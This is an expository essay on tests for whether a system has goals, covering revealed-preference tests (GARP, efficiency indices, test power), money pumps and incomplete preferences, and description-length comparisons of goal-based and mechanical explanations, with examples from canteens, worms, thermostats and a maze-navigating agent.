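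The comparison works because money is a resource, so amounts of it add up. Once we have listed the outcomes a system's goal may be about and decided what counts as part of the system, we can check whether its spending fits any single ranking of those outcomes. The system can fail this test if we choose the list and the resource beforehand.

### Paying to go round in a circle

John Wentworth, who co-wrote the toy theorem about final states, calls money a "measuring stick of utility" because payments add up across decisions and, other things being equal, more money is better than less.

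Suppose someone will pay $1 to swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, $1 to swap mushroom for anchovy, and $1 to swap anchovy for pepperoni. Let P, M and A be the values of the three pizzas in dollars. The payments imply that M ≥ P + 1, A ≥ M + 1 and P ≥ A + 1. Adding these inequalities gives 0 ≥ 3, so no values fit. After all three swaps, the person has a pepperoni pizza again and $3 less. Philosophers call a series of offers like this a *money pump*.

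Someone could still say that the buyer values the sequence of swaps or doesn't mind losing money, but this gives up the claim being tested, which was that the buyer ranks toppings and likes money.

The resource doesn't have to be money. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* counts the time and effort spent switching pizza slices as a loss. Rohin Shah's argument about trivial utility functions concerned systems in the abstract. He agreed with Wentworth that for a particular system it is often obvious what counts as a limited resource, and that the theorems then have some content.

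### The test economists use

Hardly anyone walks round a complete circle of trades, so economists look for conflicts between ordinary purchases. Suppose a school canteen spends 10 coins a day on fruit. On Monday an apple costs 2 coins and an orange costs 1, and the canteen buys 4 apples and 2 oranges. On Tuesday the prices are the other way round, and it buys 2 apples and 4 oranges. The two baskets would have cost:

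| | Monday's basket (4 apples, 2 oranges) | Tuesday's basket (2 apples, 4 oranges) |
|---|---|---|
| At Monday's prices | 10 (bought) | 8 |
| At Tuesday's prices | 8 | 10 (bought) |

On Monday the canteen could have bought Tuesday's basket plus two more oranges with the other 2 coins. It chose Monday's basket instead, so it must like Monday's basket at least as much as that larger one, and therefore more than Tuesday's basket. *GARP for Kids*, a study that tested children this way, uses the same inference. But on Tuesday the canteen could have bought Monday's basket plus two more apples, so by the same reasoning it must like Tuesday's basket more. No ranking of baskets in which more fruit is better fits both days.

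The *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, extends this to any number of purchases. The cost of basket x at prices p is p·x. If a system buys x at prices p when y costs no more (p·x ≥ p·y), it reveals that it likes x at least as much as y. Such comparisons can form a chain from x to y to z. The system violates GARP if a chain leads from x to z but it bought z at prices q when x was cheaper (q·z > q·x).

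The economist Sydney Afriat proved that purchases satisfy GARP exactly when some utility function over the goods explains them. *Experimental evidence of physician social preferences* states that we can always choose that function to be increasing (more of a good is never worse), continuous, and concave (roughly, each extra apple adds no more utility than the last one did).

The canteen example shows how the theorem is connected to the measuring stick. Let u₁ and u₂ be the values of the Monday and Tuesday baskets, and let λ₁ and λ₂ be the value of an extra coin on each day. On Monday, Tuesday's basket would have left 2 coins over, so u₁ ≥ u₂ + 2λ₁. On Tuesday, Monday's basket would have left 2 coins over, so u₂ ≥ u₁ + 2λ₂. Adding these gives 0 ≥ 2λ₁ + 2λ₂, which is impossible if coins are worth anything.

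A yes-or-no test treats small and large violations alike, so Afriat also proposed an *efficiency index*. A purchase now counts as evidence that the system prefers it to another basket only if that basket cost at most a fraction e of what the system spent. The index is the largest e at which no violation remains, and a consistent system scores 1. The canteen spent 10 coins each time when the other basket cost 8, so its index is 0.8. Loosely, it got no more from 10 coins than it could have got from 8.

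### How easily random choices pass

A system can also pass because the test is easy. Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, proposed measuring how hard the test is to pass by simulating shoppers who spend their whole budget at random. The test's power is the share of these shoppers who violate the axiom (R Documentation, *bronars*).

We can work this out by hand for the canteen. On Monday it can buy anything from 0 to 5 apples, counting fractions, and spend the rest on oranges. A basket with x apples would cost 20 − 3x on Tuesday, which is within Tuesday's budget only if x is at least 3⅓. If the canteen picked x at random, this would happen one time in three. Likewise, a random Tuesday basket would be within Monday's budget one time in three. The choices conflict only if each basket is within the other day's budget, so random choices conflict 1/3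 × 1/3 = 1/9 of the time. The test therefore has a power of only 11%, and passing it would be very little evidence that the canteen has a goal.

If we allow small inefficiencies, the power drops further. Random shoppers score below 0.9 about 7% of the time and below 0.8 only 4% of the time. An efficiency score therefore means little until we compare it with the scores of random shoppers on the same budgets.

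The canteen did worse than most random shoppers, which suggests that it wasn't choosing randomly either. It bought more of whichever fruit was more expensive. Perhaps the cook takes a high price as a sign of freshness, in which case our list of goods should have distinguished fresh fruit from stale. We could test that by letting the cook inspect the fruit before buying.

The test is useless if the budgets never cross. Suppose a firm faces the same prices every year and its budget doubles each time. It can always afford last year's basket, but it could not have afforded this year's basket last year, so no two of its choices can conflict, however it spends the money.

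### Relabelling the goods by day

Someone can defend the claim that the canteen's purchases were consistent by counting four goods instead of two: Monday apples, Monday oranges, Tuesday apples and Tuesday oranges. The canteen then bought (4, 2, 0, 0) on Monday and (0, 0, 2, 4) on Tuesday. Tuesday's fruit wasn't for sale on Monday at any price, so the canteen never turned down Tuesday's basket, and its choices no longer conflict. But this relabelling would remove any other conflict too. A canteen that spent its money by rolling dice would also pass, so the power of the test falls from 11% to zero.

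Maurice's holidays worked the same way, with each outcome labelled by what he had refused. In both cases, the label is sometimes legitimate. Ice cream on a hot day is different from ice cream in a blizzard, and the canteen may need more oranges on Tuesdays if it always serves fruit salad that day.

We can find out by watching several Mondays with different prices, so that we can compare choices involving Monday apples. We can also let the canteen order for both days in advance, with a single budget and prices that change from week to week. If the canteen really treats the days differently, its orders should fit one ranking of the four goods. If the labels only hid a conflict, the orders need not fit any such ranking and may well conflict again.

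### What the test has found in people and worms

Kurtz-David, Persitz and colleagues (2019), in *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior*, tested 33 people in a brain scanner. In each of 108 trials, a person divided tokens between two accounts at some exchange rate. If the experimenters later picked that trial for payment, they paid out one of the two accounts, chosen with even odds. Nobody satisfied GARP, but the median efficiency was 0.96, compared with 0.48 for 25,000 simulated random choosers on the same task. Even the least consistent person scored 0.78, which very few of the random choosers matched.

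The nematode *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, is at the other extreme. In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* (2023), Katzen, Chung and colleagues held each worm by the middle at the border between two streams of liquid, one carrying nutritious bacteria and the other a less nutritious kind. The worm swung its head between the streams and swallowed food by contracting its throat. These contractions, called pumps, played the role of money. When the experimenters diluted a food, each pump brought in less of it, just as a dollar buys less of something when its price rises.

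The worms used more pumps on the better food as it became denser, and most of their pumps on the worse food when the better one was dilute enough. Their average choices on seven budgets didn't violate GARP, but Katzen and colleagues calculated that random choices would pass this test 87% of the time. On a harder set of eleven budgets, random choices would pass only 6% of the time. They predicted from a curve fitted to their data that worms would pass the harder test too, but they didn't run that experiment.

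| Chooser | Budgets | Result | Random choices on the same budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The canteen (invented) | 2 | fails, efficiency 0.8 | 89% pass |
| Worms, averaged | 7 | no violations | 87% pass |
| Worms, predicted | 11 | no violations | 6% pass |
| 33 people | 108 each | all fail, median efficiency 0.96 | all fail, median efficiency 0.48 |

The evidence about the people is much better than the evidence about the worms, even though the worms look more consistent when we count only passes and failures. The people's test was so hard that no random chooser came close to passing.

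The worms' result is also weak because the choices that passed were averages over 6 to 28 worms. To stop the worms filling up, the experimenters gave each one a single pair of foods for 12 minutes, so no individual worm could contradict itself. If each worm had divided its pumps at random, the average worm would have spent about half its pumps on each food, whatever the prices. Spending half on each always satisfies GARP, because it maximises the product of the two amounts. With enough worms in each average, random feeding would therefore pass on almost any set of budgets, including the harder one. The 6% figure applies to a single random choice on each budget, not to an average of many.

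The worms' response to prices is good evidence that they weren't feeding at random, but the GARP test doesn't provide that evidence. A fairer test would take one worm through several budgets, if it could stay hungry long enough. Other work on the same species gives some reason to doubt that a worm would pass. Katzen and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which the worms' preferences between pairs of odours were mostly free of circles, though with a considerable number of exceptions. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* traces irrational choices by the worm to processes within single sensory neurons.

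People's small inconsistencies may also come from noise in their neurons. Kurtz-David and colleagues propose that the brain's calculation of value varies from moment to moment, as its response to a repeated sound or picture does. If so, a person with a steady goal can still fail GARP, so an observer should expect a noisy system with a goal to have a high efficiency score but shouldn't require a perfect one.

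Scores like these also correlate with wealth outside the laboratory. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) report a large experiment in the Netherlands in which a one standard deviation increase in consistency was associated with 15–19% more household wealth. Consistency may not have caused the difference, since having money may give people practice in handling it. But the correlation suggests that the score measures something about a person that lasts beyond the experiment.

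Most of these tests presume that the chooser is consistent until a violation turns up. In *Are consumers rational?*, Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021) start instead from the hypothesis that a consumer behaves randomly, and accept that the consumer is approximately maximising utility only if the data are strong enough to reject that hypothesis. This is the better default for judging an unfamiliar system, because it prevents a short record, or one that random choices could easily match, from counting as evidence of a goal.

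### Calling a loss an expense

Someone determined to defend a description of a system as having goals can answer any of these tests by saying that the system spent the seemingly lost resources on something it wanted. They can say that the pizza buyer enjoyed the swapping, or that the courier firm wanted to impress the customer with the €40 parcel. A commenter on Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) described this as turning a "leak" into an "expenditure".

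Thornley accepts that we can't predict whether an agent will stop paying to trade ice creams in a circle until we say whether it cares about flavours or about sequences of trades.

A judge should check the consequences of the redescription. If the pizza buyer enjoys swapping, he should keep swapping even when he has no opinion about the toppings, and he should prefer a shop that charges 50 cents a swap to one that charges a dollar. If he stops as soon as somebody points out that he is back where he started, the dollars were probably a loss. The same commenter added that a system that doesn't mind losing time, energy and materials isn't competing very hard for them. Anyone who asks about goals because the system might take resources from others should therefore worry less about such a system, however they describe it.

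### Systems that have no preference either way

Writers on AI safety have often gone further and concluded from money pumps that any agent which can't be described as maximising expected utility is liable to follow a *dominated strategy*, meaning one that leaves the agent worse off in some way it cares about and better off in none. Thornley argues that no theorem has this conclusion. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes its axioms and isn't about losses. Dutch book arguments do concern losses, but the losses come from betting odds that break the laws of probability, which is a matter of belief rather than preference. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already *complete*.

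Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Thornley illustrates a gap in preferences with someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. She doesn't prefer either, but she isn't exactly indifferent, because adding a dollar to the egg wouldn't make her prefer it. If she were exactly indifferent, as she would be between two identical banknotes, an extra dollar would be enough.

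Thornley argues that she can avoid being pumped for money by never accepting anything she likes less than something she has already turned down. Without this rule, she could start with the egg and a dollar, swap them for the album because she has no preference between the two, and then swap the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar. With the rule, she refuses the second swap and keeps the album, because she has already given up the egg and a dollar. The rule never makes her act against a preference, because she didn't prefer the egg to the album.

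Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in the comments, "Cool, I'll complete it for you then." He meant that when an agent has no preference between two things, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete the circle, and he didn't expect the agent to object. But an agent that follows Thornley's rule would object to the last swap. Thornley added that the usual money pump rules out only circular preferences, while the utility theorem also requires preferences to be transitive. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but has no preference between A and C, violates transitivity without having circular preferences.

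Another commenter found a money pump for that agent. When offered A or C, the agent sometimes takes C. It then pays a penny to move up to B and another to move up to A, which it could have had for nothing. Thornley replied that an agent that knew about the later offers would foresee these payments and take A at the start, but he said he had become less sure that it was reasonable to assume such foresight in advanced artificial systems. His argument about gaps between two options relies less on foresight, since an agent following the rule only has to remember what it refused.

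Many critics thought Thornley's title overstated, since the theorems he discusses exist and do concern some kind of consistency. But he seems to be right about the narrower claim that a system can lack a utility function without being open to exploitation.

If a system chooses unpredictably between two options, and adding a small bonus to one makes no difference, the system may have a gap in its preferences rather than a defective goal. An observer can then raise the bonus until the choice becomes reliable. The observer also has to record what the system has refused, because somebody who sees the woman take the egg over the album one week, and the album over the egg the next, might think she was choosing at random. Including refusals in the description can be gerrymandering, as it was with Maurice, but here it gives a prediction that could turn out false, which is that she will never end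 up with the egg alone after giving up the egg and a dollar.

### Turning down free gains

A system can also waste resources by refusing trades. Suppose it won't give a mushroom for a pepper, and also won't give a pepper for two mushrooms. Nobody can pump resources out of it, because it never trades. But if it had accepted both offers, it would have had the same number of peppers and one more mushroom. In a dialogue that Nate Soares reconstructed from conversations with Wentworth, the two agree that a system has a utility function only if nobody can pump resources out of it and it doesn't pass up guaranteed gains.

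They disagreed about how common the second property is. Wentworth had argued that markets, and other systems made of several agents, usually lack it. A later essay by Wentworth and David Lorell, *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), illustrates this with two people who must agree on a pizza:

| | Value to David | Value to John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

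John and David can each veto any swap. John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. Since the pair only accepts swaps that both like, no series of swaps can bring it back to a topping it gave up. But the pair has no utility function over toppings. If refusing a swap meant that the two toppings were equally good, mushroom would equal anchovy and anchovy would equal pepperoni, so mushroom would equal pepperoni, yet both men prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

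Soares replied that people who value what they are giving up will find a way to stop giving it up. Wentworth came to agree, and the essay describes how they could do it. Suppose that over a year the pair would receive 20 offers to change mushroom to anchovy and 40 to change anchovy to pepperoni. John agrees to waive all his vetoes on the first kind, and David agrees to waive about half of his on the second, chosen by coin toss. On average, 20 mushroom pizzas become anchovy and 20 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni. The number of anchovy pizzas stays the same, 20 mushroom pizzas have in effect become pepperoni, and each man gains 20 points. After enough agreements like this, the pair behaves like a single agent with one ranking.

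Wentworth and Lorell list several weak points in the argument. It requires the two men to have similar expectations about which offers will come, and it has them plan ahead when making the agreement but not when trading. A gap may also have nothing to do with vetoes, because someone may lack the information or time to compare two options, and then there are no parties to make a deal. In the dialogue, Wentworth also pointed out that the pancreas and the thalamus won't negotiate a side deal over energy. Soares accepted that many existing systems are worse at taking certain gains than at avoiding money pumps.

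A judge should therefore test for the two kinds of waste separately and give less weight to the first, since even a rock is safe from money pumps, though it also ignores free money. Tests for the second kind should offer large gains. A commenter on Thornley's essay pointed out that a person with no preference between an apple and a banana would still give up the apple for a banana and $10,000. This sort of gap in a system's preferences makes it miss only small gains, much as a dealer who buys at one price and sells at a slightly higher one misses a few trades in between. Refusing large gains of a resource that the system can use is much stronger evidence against the goal.

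### Goals that need little, and systems that can't trade

More of a resource isn't always better for a system. A monk who has taken a vow of poverty will refuse $10,000, and a cat that has just eaten will ignore a fish, but neither refusal is evidence that the system lacks a goal. Wentworth responds that we mostly care about systems that steer the world towards a small set of outcomes, and that energy or money would help with nearly any such project. He admits that this is an intuition he hasn't proved.

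The better remedy is to pick a resource that the supposed goal uses up. If the monk wants to spend his limited hours in prayer, he shouldn't walk to a distant well when an equally good one is next door. The hungry cat has limited energy for chasing. This kind of test can't support a goal that needs almost no resources, such as a doorstop's supposed goal of keeping its door open. For those goals, we need to see what happens when somebody obstructs the system.

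Bacteria need energy, but they can't accept a contract or pay a penny to exchange one thing for another. If *E. coli* wastes energy, most of it is lost as heat, and Wentworth notes that another agent would have to rebuild the bacterium's metabolism to collect it. A money pump is therefore the wrong test for bacteria. The courier firm's mistake didn't involve a pump either, and we can test bacteria the same way, by asking whether a bacterium could have had more of everything it needs by using the same energy differently. Suppose it uses 6 units of energy to take in a sugar molecule in one place and passes up molecules that would take 2 units each in another. If it can detect the difference, it could take in three molecules with the energy it now uses for one.

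Someone discussing this with Wentworth suggested that competitors do exploit a wasteful bacterium in a sense, since less wasteful strains outgrow it. This competition would make bacteria more consistent over many generations, without any individual bacterium learning from its losses. But a bacterium that seems wasteful because it maintains the machinery to digest a sugar absent from the laboratory dish may be well prepared for the places where its ancestors lived.

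### Recognising a resource in an unfamiliar world

In all these examples we knew in advance that money, food or energy was worth having. Wentworth asks what program we could run on a simulation of a world with strange physics to find its resources. Nobody has a general answer. If we had one that didn't first assume the world contained agents, we could use the resources to work out which of its parts were agents.

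Quantities that add up are easier to find than quantities that are useful to have more of. In the Game of Life, a well-known cellular automaton, the live-cell counts for two regions add up. But a live cell with more than three live neighbours dies at the next step, so a region packed with live cells empties almost at once, and having more of them is no advantage. The same problem arises in ordinary physics, where a lukewarm bath holds more heat energy than a phone battery but can't run a phone.

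The other half is to explain what makes more of something better without saying for whom. We could count how many outcomes a quantity makes possible, as Udell's argument about factories and dance steps suggests. But the count depends on which outcomes we treat as different and on what the system can do, and in a strange world we may know neither. We could also look for what many different systems gather, but we would first have to identify the systems.

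Even in our own world, some of the most useful resources don't behave like money. A commenter asked Wentworth to imagine someone about to start a project with no funds or contacts, but who understands the world so well that she is very likely to succeed. Her understanding is worth more to her than most people's savings, and she will gradually use it to get money and then results. But it doesn't add up as money does, since a second copy of a manual teaches her nothing new. She also doesn't lose it by using it. An observer who counted only her money and equipment would miss most of her resources.

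## Comparing the goal description with descriptions that mention no goal

A thermostat passes many of the tests so far. Its supposed goal is an ordinary outcome, we can draw a sensible boundary around its parts, and it doesn't burn fuel when the room is already warm. But "a metal strip bends as it cools and closes a circuit" explains its behaviour without mentioning a goal. A goal description therefore has to do better than the best description that mentions no goal. We can compare the two by their *description length*.

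### Counting the bits

The description length of a record is the number of bits needed to state a model plus the number needed to state the record given the model. An event to which the model assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits to state, so less probable events take more bits. A fair coin toss takes 1 bit.

Suppose we know the temperatures at which a thermostat made 1,000 on/off decisions, and we want to record the decisions. Without a model, this takes 1,000 bits. Suppose the description "it acts to keep the room at 20 degrees" correctly predicts 990 of them, and we give its prediction a probability of 99% each time. Each correct prediction takes −log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.0145 bits and each mistake takes −log₂ 0.01 ≈ 6.64 bits, so the whole record takes 990 × 0.0145 + 10 × 6.64 ≈ 81 bits. Even if stating the goal takes another 200 bits, we save more than 700.

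The reflex "on below 20 degrees, off otherwise" predicts the same decisions and makes the same ten mistakes, so it also needs 81 bits. It is probably a little shorter to state, because the goal description has to include the fact that the boiler warms the room. Neither this record nor a longer one of the same kind can favour the goal description over the reflex. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) places the thermostat "on the knife edge" for this reason.

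Only decisions to which the two descriptions assign different probabilities help us choose between them, however many others we observe. If one description gives the actual decision a probability of 99% and the other gives it 1%, that decision favors the first description by log₂ 99 ≈ 6.6 bits. Ten such decisions would favor the first description overall even if its statement were 60 bits longer.

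The raw record is a very weak rival, and beating it shows only that the behaviour has some pattern. Suppose the heating switched on or off 40 times during the 1,000 decisions. Then "it does whatever it did last time" is right 96% of the time:

| Description | Correct predictions | Bits for the record | What else we have to state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw record | none | 1,000 | nothing |
| Same as last time | 96% | 242 | the rule |
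| Reflex | 99% | 81 | the threshold |
| Goal | 99% | 81 | the target, and what the boiler does |

The second description saves over 700 bits without mentioning a goal or the temperature. Most of the goal description's apparent savings can therefore be obtained just from the fact that thermostats don't switch very often.

### Driftwood that fits together

John Wentworth uses compression to explain what it means for something to look optimised. He imagines finding a pile of driftwood whose pieces fit tightly together into a sphere. He conjectures that one of the best ways to compress this pile is with a program that explicitly solves for pieces that fit together. He agrees that we can describe anything as optimised for something, but thinks this doesn't matter because he is asking whether such a description compresses the pile better than any other we can think of.

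The pile also has a good alternative description that mentions no goal. If a single wooden ball cracked apart in a storm, the pieces would fit together just as well, and "one ball, broken along these lines" is about as short as "pieces shaped to fit together into a ball". If the grain of the wood continues across the joints, the pieces probably came from one ball, but if the grain shows that they came from different trees, something must have shaped them to fit. As with the thermostat, the part of the record that fits both descriptions doesn't help us choose between them.

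For systems that act, Wentworth looks for something that responds differently to different conditions and so makes its surroundings look optimised for one consistent thing. A thermostat brings a room to the same temperature from many starting points and in different weather. *E. coli* swims and tumbles differently depending on where it starts, and ends up near sugar.

On this view, the record to compress includes the surroundings as well as the system's own actions, and this can change the result of the comparison. To predict the room's temperature from the reflex, we would need to know how strong the boiler is and how quickly the walls lose heat. The goal description lets us predict "about 20 degrees" without knowing either, but so does "this room is usually about 20 degrees", which is shorter still. The goal description does best when we want to predict both the system's decisions and the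 temperature in many different houses.

Wentworth lists several problems he hasn't solved. One is that compression depends on what other information we have. A book of random numbers can't be compressed by itself, but it takes almost no bits to describe if we already have another copy. So when we compare two descriptions of a system, we should let both use the same background information. Another problem is that many goals lead to the same actions. Someone who saves half her salary might want a house or an early retirement, and her bank statements compress equally well whichever goal we assume.

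### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation. They call a system a *device* when they describe it by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an *agent* when they describe it by what it is trying to maximise. An observer starts by giving each kind of description a probability of one half, then divides the agents' half among a list of possible goals and the devices' half among a list of possible rules.

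Let M_g be the average probability of the observed actions under the goals, using those weights, and let M_d be the same average for the rules. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is an agent is M_g / (M_g + M_d). Each bit by which the agent description is shorter doubles the odds in its favour. Averaging makes gerrymandering harder, because the half of the prior probability assigned to rules is divided among all the rules someone might have chosen, so a rule that happens to fit perfectly gets only part of it.

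Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a small maze containing four coloured balloons. Each balloon is a possible goal, and a computer works out the best moves towards it from every position. An agent takes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. They average over all values of ε from 0 to 1, so nobody can choose an error rate to fit the agent's moves after seeing them.

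For example, suppose there is one best move at each of 20 steps and the triangle always takes it. The formula gives this sequence of moves a probability of 1/21, which is 4.4 bits, and naming the balloon takes at most 2 more. Recording the moves directly would take 40 bits. If the triangle makes two mistakes, they can fall among the 20 steps in 190 ways, and each can be any of three wrong moves. The probability falls to 1/(21 × 190 × 9), and the total rises to about 17 bits.

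A device reacts only to its last move and to what is directly in front of it: a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons. There are therefore 4 × 6 = 24 situations and 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible fixed rules. The first move in each situation takes 2 bits to encode, and each repeat of that move takes fewer bits than the last. A triangle that turns right at every step in open space is only ever in four situations, so encoding 25 steps takes about 26 bits instead of 50.

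The table shows their results converted to bits:

| What the triangle did | As a device | As an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 | device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 | agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of 36 | 121 | 104 | agent |
| Headed for one balloon, then went to another | 93 | 44 | agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 | device |

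The trip to the blue balloon shows that a system can be quite inefficient and still be better described as having a goal. The triangle took nearly twice as many steps as it needed, but the balloon was hard to reach, and simple reactions would explain the route even less well.

The triangle that switches goals shows how to allow exceptions without allowing everything. With a single fixed goal, the agent description takes 133 bits, more than the device description. Orseau and colleagues therefore let the goal change, but count the bits needed to state each change. At step 20, a change takes about 6.4 bits, with 4.4 for the timing and 2 for the new balloon. Recording a move directly takes only 2 bits, so explaining every move by a new goal never shortens the description. Anyone adding an exception to a goal description could likewise check whether it saves more bits than it takes to state.

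Comparing only two kinds of description can be misleading, as the random triangle shows. The method gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, but recording its 100 random moves directly takes 200 bits, fewer than either description. If we added "it moves at random" as a third possibility and gave all three equal prior probabilities, the random description's final probability would be about 95%.

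In another run the triangle followed the walls, and the device description again did better. Orseau and colleagues remark that the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" removes the temptation to say that the triangle wants to avoid walls. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't compare those two descriptions, because avoiding walls wasn't one of the four goals.

A more serious weakness is that the agent descriptions use a map of the whole maze, while the device descriptions use information about only one cell. The magenta result therefore shows only that a goal does better than one-cell reflexes. The comparison leaves out many other descriptions that mention no goal. A rule specifying which way to turn at each junction, or one that followed a scent leading to the balloon, might have done just as well.

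### Rivals that contain a copy of the goal

We could make the comparison fairer to devices by allowing every rule that a computer can follow and giving shorter programs more weight. Orseau and colleagues consider this too, but it creates a new problem. "Do whatever a good planner would do if it wanted the magenta balloon" is also a rule from inputs to outputs. Writing it as a device adds only the bits needed to write the planner, however long we watch the system. So no goal description can beat unrestricted devices by more than a fixed amount. Unrestricted devices can't beat goal descriptions by more than a fixed amount either, because a trivial utility function can turn any rule into a goal with only a few extra bits.

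A judge should therefore exclude rival descriptions that work by calculating what would serve the goal. If the best rule we can find does this, it is a goal description in different words, and its success is evidence that the system is well described as having the goal.

We could also penalize a description for the time it takes to use. AlphaGo's policy network, the part of the Go program that proposes moves, plays well without looking ahead. Orseau and colleagues point out that a mechanical description of it consists mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. But to predict a move from this goal alone, we would have to work out which moves win, and nobody can do that exactly. Even if we could, we would not predict the network's mistakes. In practice we rely on a strong player's idea of a good move, and a fair comparison would have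 to count that knowledge as part of the description.

Penalizing only devices for computation time has the opposite fault. The time agents spend planning is then ignored, and Orseau and colleagues warn that everything may start to look like an agent. They suggest compensating by counting the length of each goal twice. This might give sensible answers, but they don't explain why the factor should be two rather than three.

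Vanessa Kosoy's definition counts the length of both the goal description and the description that mentions no goal. In the version given earlier, a system has goal-directed intelligence g if every program that does as well as the system is at least g bits longer than the goal and starting beliefs together. Another version also counts the memory that the programs need and the logarithm of the time they take. Kosoy uses the logarithm so that trying all 2ⁿ possible answers adds roughly as much to the total as writing down the n-bit answer.

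The instruction "Search every line of play and pick a winning move" is only slightly longer than the rules of chess, so by length alone, perfect play is hardly more complicated than the goal of winning. Counting the time adds about 150 bits if the search has to examine 2¹⁵⁰ positions. With time counted, a system gets a high score when its goal is easy to state and check but hard to achieve. A similar problem with short searches may affect Kosoy's later work. A comment on *the learning theoretic agenda status 2023* suggests that a newer measure, ADAM, might give low scores to some very agent-like programs, because explicit optimisation algorithms are short.

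### Choosing the beliefs as well as the goal

An observer who can choose a system's beliefs as well as its goal has even more freedom. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) work out how much, assuming that the observer knows the system's whole policy. The observer invents an environment that the system supposedly believes it is in, and a success signal that the system can't see. McGregor, timorl and Virgo call this combination a *teleo-environment*. It is a permissible interpretation if the policy maximises the chance of at least one success in the invented environment, which needn't resemble the real one.

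Every policy has an interpretation of this kind. A deterministic policy is even the only optimal policy in some teleo-environment, such as one where the first departure from it makes success permanently impossible. For example, Dennett's lectern could be described as wanting something that it believes it would lose forever if it moved. A policy that sometimes acts at random can't be the only optimal one, because it is a mixture of deterministic policies, and if the mixture is optimal, each of them must be too.

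McGregor and colleagues see this as a challenge to anyone who hopes to recognise agents from their behaviour, including Orseau and colleagues. Orseau and colleagues' method can still work, because it measures how much probability a limited list of goals gives to the behaviour rather than checking whether some belief and goal would fit. But the theorem implies that the method's results depend heavily on how the observer limits and weights that list. McGregor and colleagues say that their own framework can't yet rank interpretations, and they suspect that ranking them will involve limits on a system's memory and reasoning.

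In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo look inside the system instead of comparing predictions. They ask whether its internal states can be interpreted as beliefs, and whether its actions are the best ones given those beliefs and a goal. Their test uses more evidence than behaviour alone, but passing it may not show much. McGregor and colleagues discuss a similar interpretation, in which internal states count as beliefs that change correctly with new information, and describe the conditions for it as relatively weak.

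Their framework also gives a reason to be careful when inferring beliefs from actions. Suppose a sailor has to get one warning to the coastguard. He has sent it by radio and thinks there is a 90% chance that they received it. The coastguard will have switched to channel A if they received the warning, and will otherwise still be on channel B. He should repeat the warning on channel B, because a second message is useful only if the first one failed. An observer might wrongly conclude that he thinks it did fail. In general, a system that needs to succeed only once should act as if it hasn't yet succeeded, even when it probably has.

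Limited memory can make a goal harder to detect. Imagine a driver who needs the second of two identical exits to get home but can't remember whether he has passed the first. If he always turns off, he takes the wrong exit, and if he never does, he misses both. If he tosses a coin at each exit, he gets home one time in four, which is the best he can do. McGregor and colleagues show that in a version of this problem, no interpretation updates the way the sailor's does. Random behaviour may therefore reflect poor memory rather than the lack of a goal.

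### Separating wants from mistakes

Even when we know that a system has a goal, its mistakes make it harder to tell which goal it has, because we have to infer the goal and the system's reasoning together. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a preference for short descriptions isn't enough to infer both.

At least three unhelpful pairs of a reward function and a planner fit any policy π. In the first, the system wants nothing. In the second, it wants only to do what π does. In the third, it wants to avoid doing what π does but chooses badly.

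The proof that these pairs are short has two steps. First, we can get π from the shortest pair that produces it by applying the pair's planner to its reward function. That instruction takes only a few bits, so π can't be much longer than the pair. Second, as we saw earlier, we can build each unhelpful pair from π with a few more bits, so each is only slightly longer than the shortest pair.

Suppose the shortest pair for some person takes 1,000,000 bits and the extra instructions take 100. Describing her as someone who "wants nothing" then takes at most 1,000,100 bits. If the correct account of her wants and mistakes takes 1,050,000 bits, a preference for short descriptions will count overwhelmingly against it. Even if the correct account is the shortest, it is at most 100 bits shorter than the unhelpful ones.

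Armstrong and Mindermann think the correct account is probably much longer than the shortest, because it has to separate what a person wants from their mistakes, and so has to include how far each bias distorts their choices. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. The first two unhelpful pairs don't need such details because they count nothing as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann add that Americans and Indians have given systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, so the separation seems to depend partly on who makes it.

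The critic who drew the comparison with physics replied that a description can convey more without being longer. The laws of physics also cover circumstances that never arose, yet they may be part of the shortest way to write down the history of the universe. This is a good objection to the argument about biases. Armstrong answered that two extra bits of information would be enough to exclude the three unhelpful pairs, but that others almost as empty would replace them. He thought that by the time we had excluded them all, we would have specified the right answer by hand. Nobody has measured the length of the correct account for a real person, so this part of the dispute is still open.

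Other ways of measuring simplicity don't help either. If we measure computing time, the description in which the person wants nothing takes about as long to run as her policy, since nothing more has to run. Penalising only complicated wants favours this description even more, because no wants could be simpler. Penalising only complicated planners favours the other two pairs. Requiring the wants and the planner to be of similar length doesn't help, because someone could use one unhelpful pair in half of all situations and another in the rest.

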